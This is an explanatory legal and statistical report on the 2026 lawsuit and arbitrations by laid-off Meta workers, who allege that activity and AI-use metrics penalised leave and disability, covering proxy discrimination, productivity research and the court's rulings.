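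The company could also carry forward Anna's last rating from before her leave. This would avoid penalising her for a slow return and would not depend on a short record. But it would ignore any recent improvement or decline in her work. Someone whose work was slipping before she went on leave would keep her old rating, while a colleague whose work slipped this spring would get a lower one. Recent hires may have no earlier rating, and Meta would have had to convert ratings from the system it used before Checkpoint.

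Carrying forward an earlier count works especially badly for AI use. If use of the tools is growing quickly, someone whose use was average last autumn will look like a light user compared with this spring's figures. The company would have to carry forward her position among her colleagues instead of her raw count.

A person could review each case individually, as the workers say the law requires. A good reviewer could account for the slow return, Dee's Fridays and Eve's dictation, none of which a formula handles easily. But Holland & Hart warns that a manager who just approves a ranking built on flawed inputs adds little. The firm says the reviewer must understand how the company produced the ranking and have real authority to override it.

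Lack of time is a poor reason to skip this step. An hour for each of the nearly 8,000 people Meta laid off would have come to about four years of one person's work, which is manageable for a company of its size. A more serious problem is that the reviewer learns who has been on leave, and a prejudiced one could act on it. Reviewing only people who took leave would also be unfair to colleagues whose numbers are low for other innocent reasons, such as a project that required months of reading before anyone wrote code.

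The best approach would probably combine these methods. The company would measure finished work per day worked, then review everyone near the cut-off, whether or not they had taken leave. The reviewer would see the corrected figures and the length of the record behind them, but not the reason for any absence. This would not settle how to treat a slow return, because what helps Anna may seem unfair to Carl.

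### From low activity to leave, and from leave to sex and disability

An activity score affects protected groups because activity drops when someone is on leave, and some groups take more leave than others. Leave is easy to infer from a weekly record, where 12 empty weeks from an engineer who normally works every day almost always mean some kind of leave. It is harder to infer from a total, because Anna's 1,400 units could also belong to someone who worked all 26 weeks at about half her pace.

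Official figures support the second step, though more strongly for some kinds of leave than for others. Excluding holidays, women employed full-time in the US lost 2.1% of their usual working hours to absence in 2025 and men lost 1.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Absences from work of employed full-time wage and salary workers*. The difference was widest in absences for reasons other than illness, which include parental leave and childcare problems. Women aged 25 to 54 lost 1.1% of their hours for these reasons, and men of the same age lost 0.4%.

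In California, where Meta has its headquarters, an employer can no longer infer much about a person's sex from time off to bond with a new child. California EDD, the state agency that runs the paid leave programme, reports in *Paid Family Leave (PFL) Program Statistics* that women filed 53.5% of bonding claims in the year to June 2026 and men filed 46.3%, compared with 61.2% and 38.6% in 2018–19. Yu reports in *New dads now make up more than 50% of paid family leave* that men filed 51% of the claims in calendar year 2025. The campaign group Paid Leave for All (2026) found that men's bonding claims come close to, match or exceed women's in nearly all state programmes.

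These figures count claims rather than weeks of leave, and they leave out mothers who stopped working, as a policy expert told Yu. They also exclude leave for pregnancy and childbirth. California paid 160,337 pregnancy claims through its separate disability insurance in the year to June 2026, about 21% of the claims paid under that scheme, according to California EDD's *Disability Insurance Program Statistics*. A woman who gives birth can take pregnancy leave and then bonding leave, so she is likely to have a longer gap in her activity data than a new father. A score based on total activity could therefore penalise fathers almost as often as mothers, but penalise mothers more heavily.

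This weakens one part of the workers' case. If Meta's scores counted only bonding leave against people, it might be hard to show that the scores disproportionately harmed women. That argument is stronger for pregnancy leave and for leave to care for a sick relative, where women filed 62.1% of California's claims and men 32.4%. A father could still claim that he was penalised for taking leave.

Leave is also connected with disability. Brown and colleagues found that 51% of leaves were for the employee's own illness and 25% for a new child. Not every illness is a disability, so these figures do not show how much more leave disabled people take. The UK's Office for National Statistics makes a more direct comparison, estimating that people with long-term health conditions lost 4.0% of their working hours to sickness in 2025, compared with 1.0% for people without them. A long-term condition is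 not the same as a disability under American law, but the difference in definition probably does not explain a fourfold gap.

#### Why averages understate the problem

Averages like these can make activity look like a harmless proxy because they hide how uneven absence is. If every woman lost 0.8 percentage points more of her hours than every man, her score would hardly change. In practice, most people miss little work in a given half-year, but a few miss months of it and end up near the bottom of the ranking, where a company looks for people to lay off.

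Research on lending offers a way to measure this. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes looking for the range of a variable's values that most strongly indicates membership of a group, instead of relying on an average association across all values. Suppose a company has 400 women and 600 men. Twenty of the women, all of whom took at least four months of pregnancy and bonding leave, have output scores below 40, as do two of the men. The correlation between being a woman and scoring below 40 is only about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet 91% of the people scoring below 40 are women, and laying off everyone in that range would mostly affect women who took leave.

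Sharma's test is based on a ratio called the Bayes factor. In this example, 5% of the women score below 40, compared with a third of 1% of the men. A woman is therefore 15 times as likely as a man to score below 40, so the Bayes factor is 15. The odds that an employee picked at random is a woman are 400 to 600. Multiplying them by 15 gives odds of 10 to 1 that an employee with a score below 40 is a woman.

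The ratio is fairer to small groups than a fixed percentage would be. Suppose an auditor treated a measure as a proxy only if 95% of the people in some range belonged to one group. This would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the staff, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, such as people with a particular disability. The auditor would miss nearly every proxy for the smaller group. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, tested the method on synthetic and public data, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on employment records.

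### Why deleting the protected field does not help

The formula that gave Anna 67 has no field for sex, pregnancy or leave, so deleting those fields from the company's database would not change her score. Researchers call leaving out such fields "fairness through unawareness". It is ineffective because other data also carry the protected information, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call such overlaps "redundant encodings", a term that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates with a bank that uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. The bank's data do not include skin colour, but a postcode may partly stand in for it.

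In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) gives an example closer to the Meta dispute. An algorithm that recommends people for promotion ignores sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave, which may correlate closely with sex.

A company could deliberately use such a measure to hide a preference it cannot admit to. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this "masking" but suggests that discrimination through a proxy probably happens more often by accident. An activity score would lower Anna's position by the same amount in either case, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether the company meant to discriminate.

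Deleting people's leave dates would make matters worse, because the company needs them to calculate a leave-neutral score. The company could instead withhold the dates from the people who make the selection. Payroll staff could supply the number of days each person worked, and a program could calculate a rate from that number and pass on only the rate. Sharma similarly uses the protected trait to find proxies and calculate the adjustment, but withholds the trait from the model that makes the decision.

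A company could also stop using the measure altogether. But Barocas and Selbst warn that removing proxies often removes information relevant to the decision, and output is clearly of some relevance to who is good at a job. Fagan proposes that a decision-maker should drop a proxy when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. If two methods are equally accurate, it should use the one that reveals less about the protected trait. Anna's output per day predicts her future pace at least as well as her total does and reveals much less about her leave, so under this rule the company should use the daily rate.

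An employee with a chronic illness may need leave again next year, so her low total could predict next year's total better than her daily rate does. An employer that used the total for this reason would be counting her expected leave against her. That is close to what the negative-factor rule forbids, so accuracy cannot be the only test for choosing a measure.

Fagan also describes how to tell whether a variable is only a proxy. A bank might find that customers who have changed their last name default more often. If the name change stops predicting default once the bank adds marital status to its model, it was a proxy for divorce. An auditor could similarly add weeks of leave to a model that uses output totals to predict how fast people work. If the totals then stop predicting speed, they were mainly measuring leave.

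The workers have requested an audit that, according to FindLaw, would cover the "inputs, weights, and outputs" of the selection process and check whether leave status, accommodation status or "any proxy" was an input. An auditor who only searched for a field called "leave" would find nothing wrong with the formula that penalised Anna.

### How well activity tracks performance

Recent studies of software developers give little reason to think that activity metrics reliably measure how well people do their jobs, which makes the metrics harder to defend.

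A person's activity can fall on one metric and rise on another. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 developers who disclosed a disability in their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each person's public activity before and after 18 December 2024, when GitHub made its AI coding assistant, Copilot, free to all users. In five of the seven disability groups, the typical developer made fewer commits (saved sets of code changes) but changed more lines of code. For developers with ADHD, the median changes were 21 fewer commits and 3,412 more lines.

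A manager would think that these developers had slowed down if he or she counted commits, but sped up if he or she counted lines of code. The choice of measure could matter a great deal near a cut-off. The number of developers with ADHD who made fewer than 25 commits rose from 10 to 21, out of 61.

Only one of the changes that Sesari and colleagues found was statistically significant: an increase in lines changed among people who described themselves simply as "disabled". The researchers could not tell who had used Copilot, and they did not match the 70 developers in their comparison group to the others. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI tools, but it shows that two common measures of output can give conflicting results.

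Sesari and colleagues also summarise research by Stray and others (2026) that is relevant to AI-use scores. The research covered 703 code repositories over two years at NAV IT, part of the Norwegian public sector. Developers who used AI tools made more commits and changed more code than those who did not, but they had already been more active before the tools arrived. Their activity did not rise by a statistically significant amount after they adopted the tools, although they felt more productive.

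A company that saw only the later figures could easily credit AI for a difference that already existed. If busy people also tend to use AI more, a combined score partly counts the same activity twice. It then also counts an absence twice, as it did when Anna's leave lowered both her output and her AI-use scores.

Measures taken from the same code records may be only weakly related. *SpaceX* (2025), a study of productivity metrics, found a correlation of only 0.17 between developers' average daily commit time and the amount of code they changed, which means one measure explains about 3% of the variation in the other. The study also notes that some programming languages need more lines than others for the same task, and that experienced programmers may need fewer. A line count could therefore rank an expert below a beginner.

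None of these studies compares activity with an independent judgement of the finished work. They give good reason to distrust a ranking based on one count, but they cannot show how often such a ranking would pick the wrong people.

#### Monitoring and disabled workers

There is much less evidence on how monitoring affects disabled workers, and it comes mainly from interviews. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), workers described managers harassing some employees with disability accommodations for taking breaks they needed. One participant, who later became a manager, said the systems affect disabled people disproportionately because they single out anyone who falls outside standard "norms". Other workers skipped water and toilet breaks for fear of missing productivity targets. These accounts show how monitoring can harm workers, but not how common that harm is.

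In a July 2024 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nearly one-third of US workers with a condition that limits their work had requested or made changes to help them do their job better. Some of those changes, such as dictation or extra breaks, would alter what monitoring software records without making the person worse at the job.

AI-use scores may create a similar problem. Sesari and colleagues describe studies in which developers with visual impairments found AI coding tools helpful but reported that some did not work well with screen readers, which read text aloud. Others felt overwhelmed when Copilot made many suggestions quickly. A developer who turned the tool off for either reason would get a low score that was a poor measure of her willingness to use AI. Research on such cases has developed slowly. One review that Sesari and colleagues cite found only 39 papers from 2013 to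 2023 that explicitly dealt with disabled people as members of software teams.

### The employers' case for activity metrics

Employers have good reasons to want numerical measures of work. A large company has to compare people who work for hundreds of managers, some generous and some harsh. A count applies the same rule to everyone, and an employee who thinks the count is wrong can point to work it missed. A count can also protect a quiet engineer whose manager overlooks her, or one who works from another office.

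Numbers may also limit the effect of a manager's prejudice. The EEOC guidance on performance standards quotes the view that clear expectations and accurate measures, applied consistently, "help to reduce the chances of discriminatory ratings". Several of the Meta plaintiffs' accounts support this, because they blame managers who resented their leave. A fair count of their work would have given them evidence to set against a manager's opinion.

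Activity data can reduce the effect of a manager's bias or make it worse, depending on how the company calculates the scores. Suppose Anna's manager resents her leave and rates her 50 instead of 80. If the company relies on ratings alone, she is 20 points behind Carl. If it adds leave-neutral scores for output and AI use, she scores 75 and is only 5 points behind him. But if it adds the raw totals instead, she scores 52 and is 28 points behind.

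The evidence that activity metrics reduce bias in practice is weak. In its guidance, the EEOC discusses performance management in general, not keystrokes or tokens, and assumes that the measures are accurate. A keystroke count that records Eve's dictation as idleness is inaccurate, even if the company applies it to everyone in the same way.

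## Meta's answer and the court's rulings, from July 2026

In response to the lawsuit, Meta says that activity scores played no part in the layoffs. Most of its evidence comes from Linh Doan, its director of human resources business partner enablement. She signed one declaration when Meta opposed the emergency order in mid-July, and a longer one on 23 July, after Judge Orrick told Meta to explain four of the selections. A declaration is a written statement made under penalty of perjury, so Doan had good reason to be accurate. But her declarations are still one side's evidence, and the workers' lawyers had not yet been able to test them through discovery.

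### What Doan told the court

Doan stated in the first declaration that business leaders made the selections by documented, neutral criteria, and that no plaintiff lost a job because of leave, disability or a decision by AI, as Sellers reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (2026). CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* gives the fullest account of the longer declaration and lists eight permitted criteria. Two concern performance (past record and latest rating), and three concern the job (level, function and location). The others are tenure, specialised skills and "spans and layers", Meta's term for how many people report to a manager and how far an employee is from Mark Zuckerberg in the hierarchy.

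According to Doan, Meta settled the criteria before anyone chose names, and tied them to a business rationale. Each leader then applied one or more of them to a "decisional unit", the group of employees from which the leader chose, and could not deviate from the criteria. Fixing the criteria first is a sensible but incomplete safeguard. It makes it harder to pick a person and then find a reason, but a leader who knows the team can often predict whom a criterion will affect.

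Most of the eight criteria have little to do with leave. An employee's location and job function stay the same while she is away, and her tenure normally keeps growing. Performance ratings are the obvious exception. For the demoted manager in the complaint, job level and team size may be exceptions too, because a demotion after medical leave could have changed both. If so, a leader who looked only at the organisation chart could still have acted on a consequence of his leave.

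Doan wrote that AI "did not assist anyone in making selection decisions" and that nobody used it to calculate performance scores, rank employees or recommend criteria. She also denied that the selection criteria included token use, AI-adoption metrics or data for training the "second brain" agents. Her account contradicts the workers' allegation of algorithmically assisted ranking and goes well beyond Meta's public position that people made the decisions.

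Doan gave two reasons why the keystroke programme could not have affected the selection. First, Meta launched it on 22 April, a day after announcing it in an internal memo, when the selection was "already well underway" and leaders had confirmed some decisions. Second, neither HR nor the business leaders could access its data. The dates support Meta, but they don't rule out an effect on decisions that leaders had not yet confirmed. The statement about access is harder to reconcile with a Meta engineer's report in June that databases of the programme's data had been open to anyone in the company. Doan may have meant that leaders had no authorised access, or the databases may have become open only after the selection. There is no public evidence that any leader looked at them.

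Doan also said that leaders assessed everyone "uniformly", whether or not they had taken leave, and could not access leave information during the selection. An employee's immediate manager would normally know that she was on maternity leave, so Doan's statement makes most sense if the leaders who decided were more senior and worked from records that did not show leave. The statement conflicts with the account of the man who says a manager told him that applying for leave would "definitely" end in termination. Either that manager was wrong about how the selection worked, or leave was more visible than Doan believed.

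If the leaders did not know who had been on leave, that is a good defence against a claim that they deliberately punished people for taking it. But they also could not have corrected a rating that leave had lowered. Treating everyone the same does not fix that problem, just as it does not excuse a no-fault attendance policy that counts protected leave as absence.

### How a past rating could carry leave into the decision

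In her longer declaration, Doan denied that AI calculated performance scores but, as CXM points out, did not address whether employees' own use of AI had affected their ratings. A manager could mark someone down for using AI too little even if no software calculated the score.

Wiessner reports a wider denial, in which Meta also said it did not base performance reviews on AI usage. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's message to staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Both statements could be true if Meta was distinguishing the amount of AI use from its results, or was referring only to ratings for 2025.

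Doan described one plaintiff's year-end 2025 rating as "Consistently Met Expectations" and another's as "Met Most Expectations". Neither is one of Checkpoint's four ratings, so both probably come from the earlier system. If leaders mostly used these older ratings, the alleged drops in Checkpoint scores would explain few of the layoff selections. AI use would also be a less likely cause, because it became a formal part of reviews only in 2026.

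Leave itself could have lowered the older ratings, with or without AI. Suppose a manager gives "Consistently Met Expectations" to anyone who finishes 9 to 12 projects in a year, and a higher rating to anyone who finishes more. One scientist works at a pace of 16 projects a year and another at 12. Both take three months of leave, so they finish 12 and 9, and both get "Consistently Met Expectations". Without the leave, the faster scientist would have received a higher rating, while the slower one's rating would have been the same.

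Suppose a leader who knows nothing about the leave has to cut two people from the group and picks these two because everyone else has a higher rating. The criterion is neutral, but the faster scientist lost her job because of her leave, while Meta could argue that it would have dismissed the slower one anyway. So proof that a manager failed to adjust for leave would not settle every case. Each worker would have to show how the manager treated the months of absence and whether that changed the rating enough to affect the selection.

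The engineer who says his manager lowered his rating for "broken time" describes this kind of effect. But a former employee wrote in 2025 that Meta told staff it prorated their expectations, and a manager who did this properly would have given the faster scientist the higher rating. Published accounts of Doan's declarations do not mention whether managers adjusted the ratings used in the layoffs. Meta would have had an obvious reason to raise this if it could show that they had, but Orrick asked about four individual selections, so the omission is only weak evidence against the company.

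### Why "people or AI" does not settle a claim about leave

Even if everything Doan says about AI is true, the faster scientist still has a claim. Carlton Fields notes that the negative-factor rule covers layoffs. Both that rule and Title VII's ban on unjustified disparate impact apply whether a person or a program chose who to lay off.

A company could also let software choose every employee to lay off, based on work finished per day at the office, without human review. Many employees would object to that, but someone who had taken leave would struggle to show that her leave had counted against her.

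Whether AI was involved does matter, for three reasons. California's rules on automated decision systems apply only if such a system at least helped people decide. An AI-generated ranking in a leader's files would contradict Doan's sworn statement and give an arbitrator reason to doubt the rest of her account. Software can also repeat the same error across thousands of people, while managers may handle leave differently from one team to the next.

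The emphasis on AI has probably hurt the workers in court. It drew a lot of attention to the case, but it also made Meta's denial look like a direct answer. When Orrick said he might reconsider, he asked for evidence on "whether and how AI was used", according to a statement by the workers' lawyers quoted in Carrier Management. A review in which a manager held medical leave against a worker could help that worker win an arbitration even if it didn't show whether or how AI was used.

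### The order of 17 July

To get a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that she is likely to win on the merits, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" on the merits can still get an order if the balance of hardships tips sharply in her favour and she meets the other two requirements.

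#### The merits

The workers met the lower standard on the merits but did not show that they were likely to win. Orrick had sharply conflicting declarations, according to Sellers, and no discovery had tested Meta's account. The workers could describe their own leave, their ratings and what their managers had told them, but not how Meta chose whom to lay off, because, as he put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened".

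He therefore felt bound to accept Meta's account of how it had used AI, since the workers had nothing to rebut it, as Wiessner explains. This is a reasonable way to decide an emergency motion, but it favours whichever side holds the records. Employees who lose access to company systems the day they are given notice can hardly produce an internal spreadsheet two months later, even if one exists.

According to Black, the workers' lawyers said in a news release after the ruling that the order "confirms that the core of this case is moving forward". That description favors their side, because the arbitrations would have continued whatever Orrick decided, and "serious questions" means only that a claim deserves a proper investigation.

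#### Harm that money can repair

Most of the motion failed because the workers had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award cannot put right. According to Manatt, the workers listed five such harms: the loss of health insurance, protected leave time, unvested shares, immigration status, and the ability to "undo" the layoffs once they were final. Orrick thought damages, back pay or similar relief in arbitration could remedy all of these except the loss of immigration status. He cited earlier rulings involving Hawaiian Airlines and the University of Arizona.

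Unvested shares are the easiest case. An employee receives them only if she still works for the company on certain dates, and an arbitrator can look up what they would have been worth.

Health insurance is a more difficult issue. At the hearing on 16 July, Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, argued that the workers were losing only the company's subsidy, not their coverage, Carrier Management reports. Americans who lose a job can usually stay on their employer's plan for a time if they pay the full premium. An arbitrator can later refund the extra cost, but that is little help to someone who cannot afford the premium during cancer treatment. To argue convincingly that a refund is not enough, a worker would need to show that she herself would go without care.

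The workers' lawyer Barbara Cowan argued that "there's no do-over for bonding with a new baby". A layoff directly takes away a mother's pay, her benefits and the job she expected to return to, rather than her time with the baby, and an arbitrator can value or restore all three. Cowan's argument is strongest for a mother who has to spend her leave looking for work, because no award can give her back the first months of her child's life.

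MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026) quotes Orrick as saying he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off". He nevertheless concluded that the hardships and the public interest did not favour the workers, because arbitration could remedy their losses. Keeping 26 people on the payroll for a few more months would have cost a company of Meta's size little, so if he had thought their losses were permanent, he might well have found that this part of the test favoured them.

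### The four visa holders

Four of the plaintiffs, Does 4, 9, 15 and 26, are in the United States on Meta-sponsored work visas. When their employment ends, they have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country, and they cannot work in the meantime. At the July hearing, Orrick signalled that he would look more closely at these four than at the other plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*.

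If the period began on 22 July, when the first separations were due, it would have ended on 20 September, or earlier if the government allowed less than the full 60 days. An arbitration is unlikely to finish in that time. An arbitrator could later award lost pay to a scientist who had moved back to India with her family, but could not restore her right to live and work in the United States.

Orrick disagreed with Meta that the danger to visa holders was speculative. "Loss of immigration is different", he wrote, and in a passage that Manatt quotes, he said that their circumstances "likely constitute irreparable harm and may warrant injunctive relief". In Meta's favour, these employees had known since 20 May that they would need a new sponsor, which gave them up to four months to look. That is longer than the grace period suggests, but still short for someone recovering from an illness or with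 a new baby.

Orrick denied the restraining order for all 26 workers, including the four visa holders, but ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected those four. The workers had shown that the four might suffer irreparable harm, but not that their selection was likely to be unlawful, and Meta's explanation would help him judge whether it was. Some coverage overstated what the four had won. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* describes them as having "won partial relief".

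#### Meta's explanations

Meta met the deadline with Doan's longer declaration. The table lists her explanations, as CXM reports them, and adds a way to test each.

| Plaintiff | Leave or accommodation | Meta's reason for the selection | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 4, scientist | On parental leave when the notice came | Job level, then lower performance than the peers Meta kept | Whether his 2025 rating covered any of his leave |
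| Doe 26, scientist | Had returned from parental leave less than two weeks earlier | Job level, then performance | Whether the ratings used covered any of her leave |
| Doe 9, designer | Had an approved accommodation | Lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need | Whether the designers Meta kept had that experience |
| Doe 15, engineer | Had a health condition and requested leave | A rating of "Met Most Expectations", which counts as below expectations | Whether the rating came before the condition and the request, as Meta says |

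Meta's case looks strongest against Doe 15. If his manager gave the rating before he became ill or asked for leave, the leave cannot have lowered it, and his review and medical records should make the dates easy to check. The complaint also includes an engineer whose manager allegedly lowered his rating because of an injury. Published accounts do not say whether he is Doe 15. If he is, the two sides disagree about the order of events.

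Meta described Doe 4's rating as "the lowest rating that does not fall below expectations". Meta presents this as a weakness, but it also means he was doing his job acceptably and lost it in a comparison with colleagues. A small reduction for leave could therefore have made the difference. But if all his leave fell in 2026, it cannot have affected what he achieved in 2025.

Meta added that it had kept 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it. This is good evidence that leave did not automatically lead to a layoff. It doesn't show that leave made no difference, because the figure doesn't include the leave-takers Meta dismissed. If Doe 4 was the only one, Meta dismissed one of 14 leave-takers, or 7%. If it dismissed six others as well, the rate was seven of 20, or 35%. Showing whether leave made a difference would also require the layoff rate among colleagues in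 the group who had not taken leave.

The same difficulty applies to Doe 26. Meta cut nearly 40% of her team and said that nobody else it selected from her group had any history of leave. With a cut that large, her selection needs no special explanation. But if she was the only person in the group who had taken leave, nobody else selected could have had a history of it, so Meta's statement is not evidence about her rating.

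The length of her leave could be more informative. She returned between about 7 May and 20 May, so a single continuous leave would have had to last more than 18 to 20 weeks to have started in 2025. A new mother who combined pregnancy leave with bonding leave could easily have been away that long, but a shorter leave could not have reduced her output for a year-end 2025 rating.

By Meta's account, Doe 9's selection depended on skills, so a low activity score would not explain it. The designer would do better to ask when the business began to need this experience and whether a colleague without it kept a job.

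To produce the figures for these groups, Meta must have matched its leave records with its layoff decisions, at least for the teams of Doe 4 and Doe 26. It could presumably do the same for the whole company, which would provide the comparison of layoff rates that the workers lack.

### The August hearing and the last known position

The workers' motion for a preliminary injunction was still pending after the July order. CXM's *Judge Won’t Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open* reports that Orrick said he would likely rule on it in August and might change his mind if he learned more about the layoffs. The workers' lawyers had a little over five weeks to find evidence, mainly by asking current and former Meta employees to come forward.

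In July the workers had asked the court to stop layoffs that were not yet final. The separations began on 22 July, so by August the workers also needed a more intrusive order, one that would put people back in their jobs until their arbitrations ended. Courts are generally more reluctant to make a company reverse a decision than to make it wait. Meta opposed the motion and called the effect of granting it "dangerous", according to MLex. A company might reasonably worry that other laid-off workers with arbitration agreements would ask courts for the same protection.

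At the hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the record did not persuade him that the workers were likely to succeed on the merits, and that they were unlikely to get the injunction. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could also pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs, Miller reports.

This was less of a reversal than it might seem, because in July he had also found that the workers had not shown a likelihood of success, and "serious questions" is a lower standard. The August remarks suggest that nothing the workers had submitted since July filled the gap he had identified. It isn't publicly known whether any Meta insider had responded to their appeal.

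His suggestion about the audit creates a practical problem for the workers. In the complaint, quoted by Finet, they ask for an auditor to "recompute selection scores" after removing the effects of leave and accommodations. If Doan is right, those scores never existed, and an auditor would have to start from the performance ratings and the managers' reasons for them. The workers would be wise to request those records too, so that the auditor does not simply conclude that there was no AI score.

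The hearing on 24 August is the last reported step in the court case. As of early December 2026, no written ruling on the preliminary injunction or separate decision on the four visa holders is publicly known. No appeal has been reported either. The losing side could appeal a ruling to the Ninth Circuit, but a judge's remarks at a hearing are not an appealable order.

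## Arbitration and the evidence that could settle the claim

In arbitration, the 26 workers can seek the internal records they lacked in court. They had started proceedings with the American Arbitration Association (AAA) by July 2026. No decision is publicly known as of early December, although an arbitrator could issue one without it becoming public.

### How the arbitrations work

Each worker has to prove her own claim. The American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026) set the default procedure, which Meta's agreements may modify. Each side must name its witnesses and hand over the documents it plans to rely on. Meta is unlikely to produce a damaging spreadsheet under that rule, but a worker can ask the arbitrator to order more documents. She must reasonably believe that they exist and that they are "relevant and material" to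 the outcome. The arbitrator would probably order Meta to produce the list from which a leader chose names in her group, but probably not every Metamate log in the company.

The arbitrator can also order depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before the hearing. At the hearing, each side can question the other's witnesses. An arbitrator may accept a written statement instead of live testimony but decides how much weight to give it. Linh Doan's declarations, which Judge Orrick felt bound to accept, could therefore count for less if Meta did not make her available for questioning. Meta can use the same rules to ask for a worker's medical records or messages to a manager.

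If Meta deliberately disobeyed an order to produce records, the arbitrator could infer that the records would have hurt its case. That rule doesn't clearly cover a dashboard that overwrote its May figures before any arbitrator had issued an order. Manatt reports that the workers asked Orrick in July to make Meta preserve all data, but he denied the motion that included this request. Meta still has a general legal duty to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

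Arbitrators can issue injunctions too. A visa holder could ask one to restore her job until the case ends, but she would normally have to wait for the AAA to appoint an arbitrator. The AAA offers emergency relief before then only if both sides have agreed to it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration Supplementary Rules* (2024) may apply to these claims. They allow the association (AAA) to coordinate 25 or more similar demands against one company if the workers' lawyers are working together. The Meta group is just large enough, but it isn't publicly known whether the AAA has applied the rules to it. Each worker would still file separately and get her own decision. A "process arbitrator" could settle shared administrative disputes, and one arbitrator could hear several of the cases, which would give that arbitrator a much better understanding of Meta's selection process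 by the later ones.

The mass rules also provide for joint mediation, which must begin within 120 days of the deadline for Meta's answer, though any party can decline it. A settlement there could end all 26 cases without a ruling on whether leave had counted against the workers.

### What stays secret

The hearings are private, and the AAA and the arbitrator must keep the case confidential. This duty does not bind the worker or Meta, but their agreement might require confidentiality, and the arbitrator can order it at either side's request. Meta would have a strong argument for such an order if the evidence included a formula for ranking its staff. The AAA may publish a decision after removing the names. A decision can also become public if one side asks a court to enforce it.

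Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but is not involved in this case, told Wiessner that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The 26 may be slightly better off. Three law firms backed their complaint, and if the same lawyers handle the arbitrations, a lawyer who sees a ranking in one case will know to request it in the next. A confidentiality order could still prevent the lawyer from reusing the document. The thousands of other people Meta laid off might never learn that the ranking existed.

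### The arguments for and against arbitration

Arbitration has some advantages for workers. The arbitrator must normally decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing and give written reasons. The arbitrator can also award anything a court could, including lawyers' fees. A worker who brings an honest claim and loses will not normally have to reimburse Meta for the arbitration's cost. Employers also find it harder to end a case early in arbitration. In court, companies routinely ask a judge to rule for them before trial, but an AAA arbitrator may consider such a request only if the company first shows that the request is likely to succeed.

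Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer, nevertheless told Black that the deck is "heavily stacked" against the Meta workers. One reason is that Meta is a "repeat player". A large company may appear in many arbitrations, while a worker usually appears in one, so an arbitrator who wants future appointments has a financial reason to avoid upsetting the company. The AAA requires arbitrators to disclose possible conflicts and lets either side object, which reduces but does not remove this problem. Markovitz also expects the decisions to have little effect as precedents, even if the workers win. The loser has few grounds for appeal, so an arbitrator's misreading of the negative-factor rule might stand.

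Arbitration could work reasonably well for a worker with direct evidence, such as the engineer whose manager allegedly marked him down for "broken time". But it is a poor way to find out whether Meta's selection process penalised leave in general, because that requires records about thousands of people who are not parties to the case.

Courts have sent some claims against Meta to arbitration but not others. In January 2026 a California state judge refused to order arbitration of a former engineer's suit alleging bias against white men (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*). Three months earlier a federal judge in New York ordered arbitration for a former employee who alleged retaliation for complaining about sexist treatment of female colleagues. The judge ruled that the federal law against forced arbitration of sexual misconduct disputes did not protect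 his case (Elletson, 2025, *Meta Pushes Suit Over Sexism Complaints Into Arbitration*). The 26 workers have not tried to avoid arbitration.

### How *Mobley v. Workday* differs

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies that they discriminated. Job applicants have no arbitration agreement with Workday, so his case can proceed in open court.

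In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. This preliminary ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated. The case was still pending when Black described it in late July 2026.

Mobley's lawyers can seek evidence about how a tool treated a very large number of applicants, and a ruling on that evidence could help everyone who joins his case. Each Meta worker, however, may have to argue for the same kind of evidence separately. A victory for Mobley would not decide the Meta claims, because his case concerns a software supplier's responsibility for hiring, and no one disputes that Meta is responsible for its own layoffs.

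### The audit the workers want

Orrick suggested that the workers could pursue an independent audit in arbitration. The AAA's rules do not mention this kind of audit, but an arbitrator could order Meta to produce the necessary records and let an expert examine them. One audit covering all 26 workers would be cheaper than 26 separate ones, but it would probably need Meta's agreement because an arbitrator normally has power only over the case they are hearing.

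The auditor would first establish what information was used in the selection, how much weight each item had and what the results were. The auditor would then check whether any item recorded leave or an accommodation, or acted as a proxy for one. Finally, the auditor would recalculate the results without the effects of leave and see whose selection changed. The table lists the records this would require.

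| Record | What could help the worker | What could help Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The selection list for her group, including earlier versions and their dates | A column of activity or AI-use scores, or her name appearing only after she asked for leave | Criteria that predate the names and match those Doan described |
| Logs showing who opened activity data and what leaders asked Metamate | A leader looked up scores or requested a ranking | Complete logs in which nobody involved in the selection did either |
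| Performance ratings, managers' notes and targets | A full-year target for someone who worked part of the year | A target that the manager reduced for her leave |
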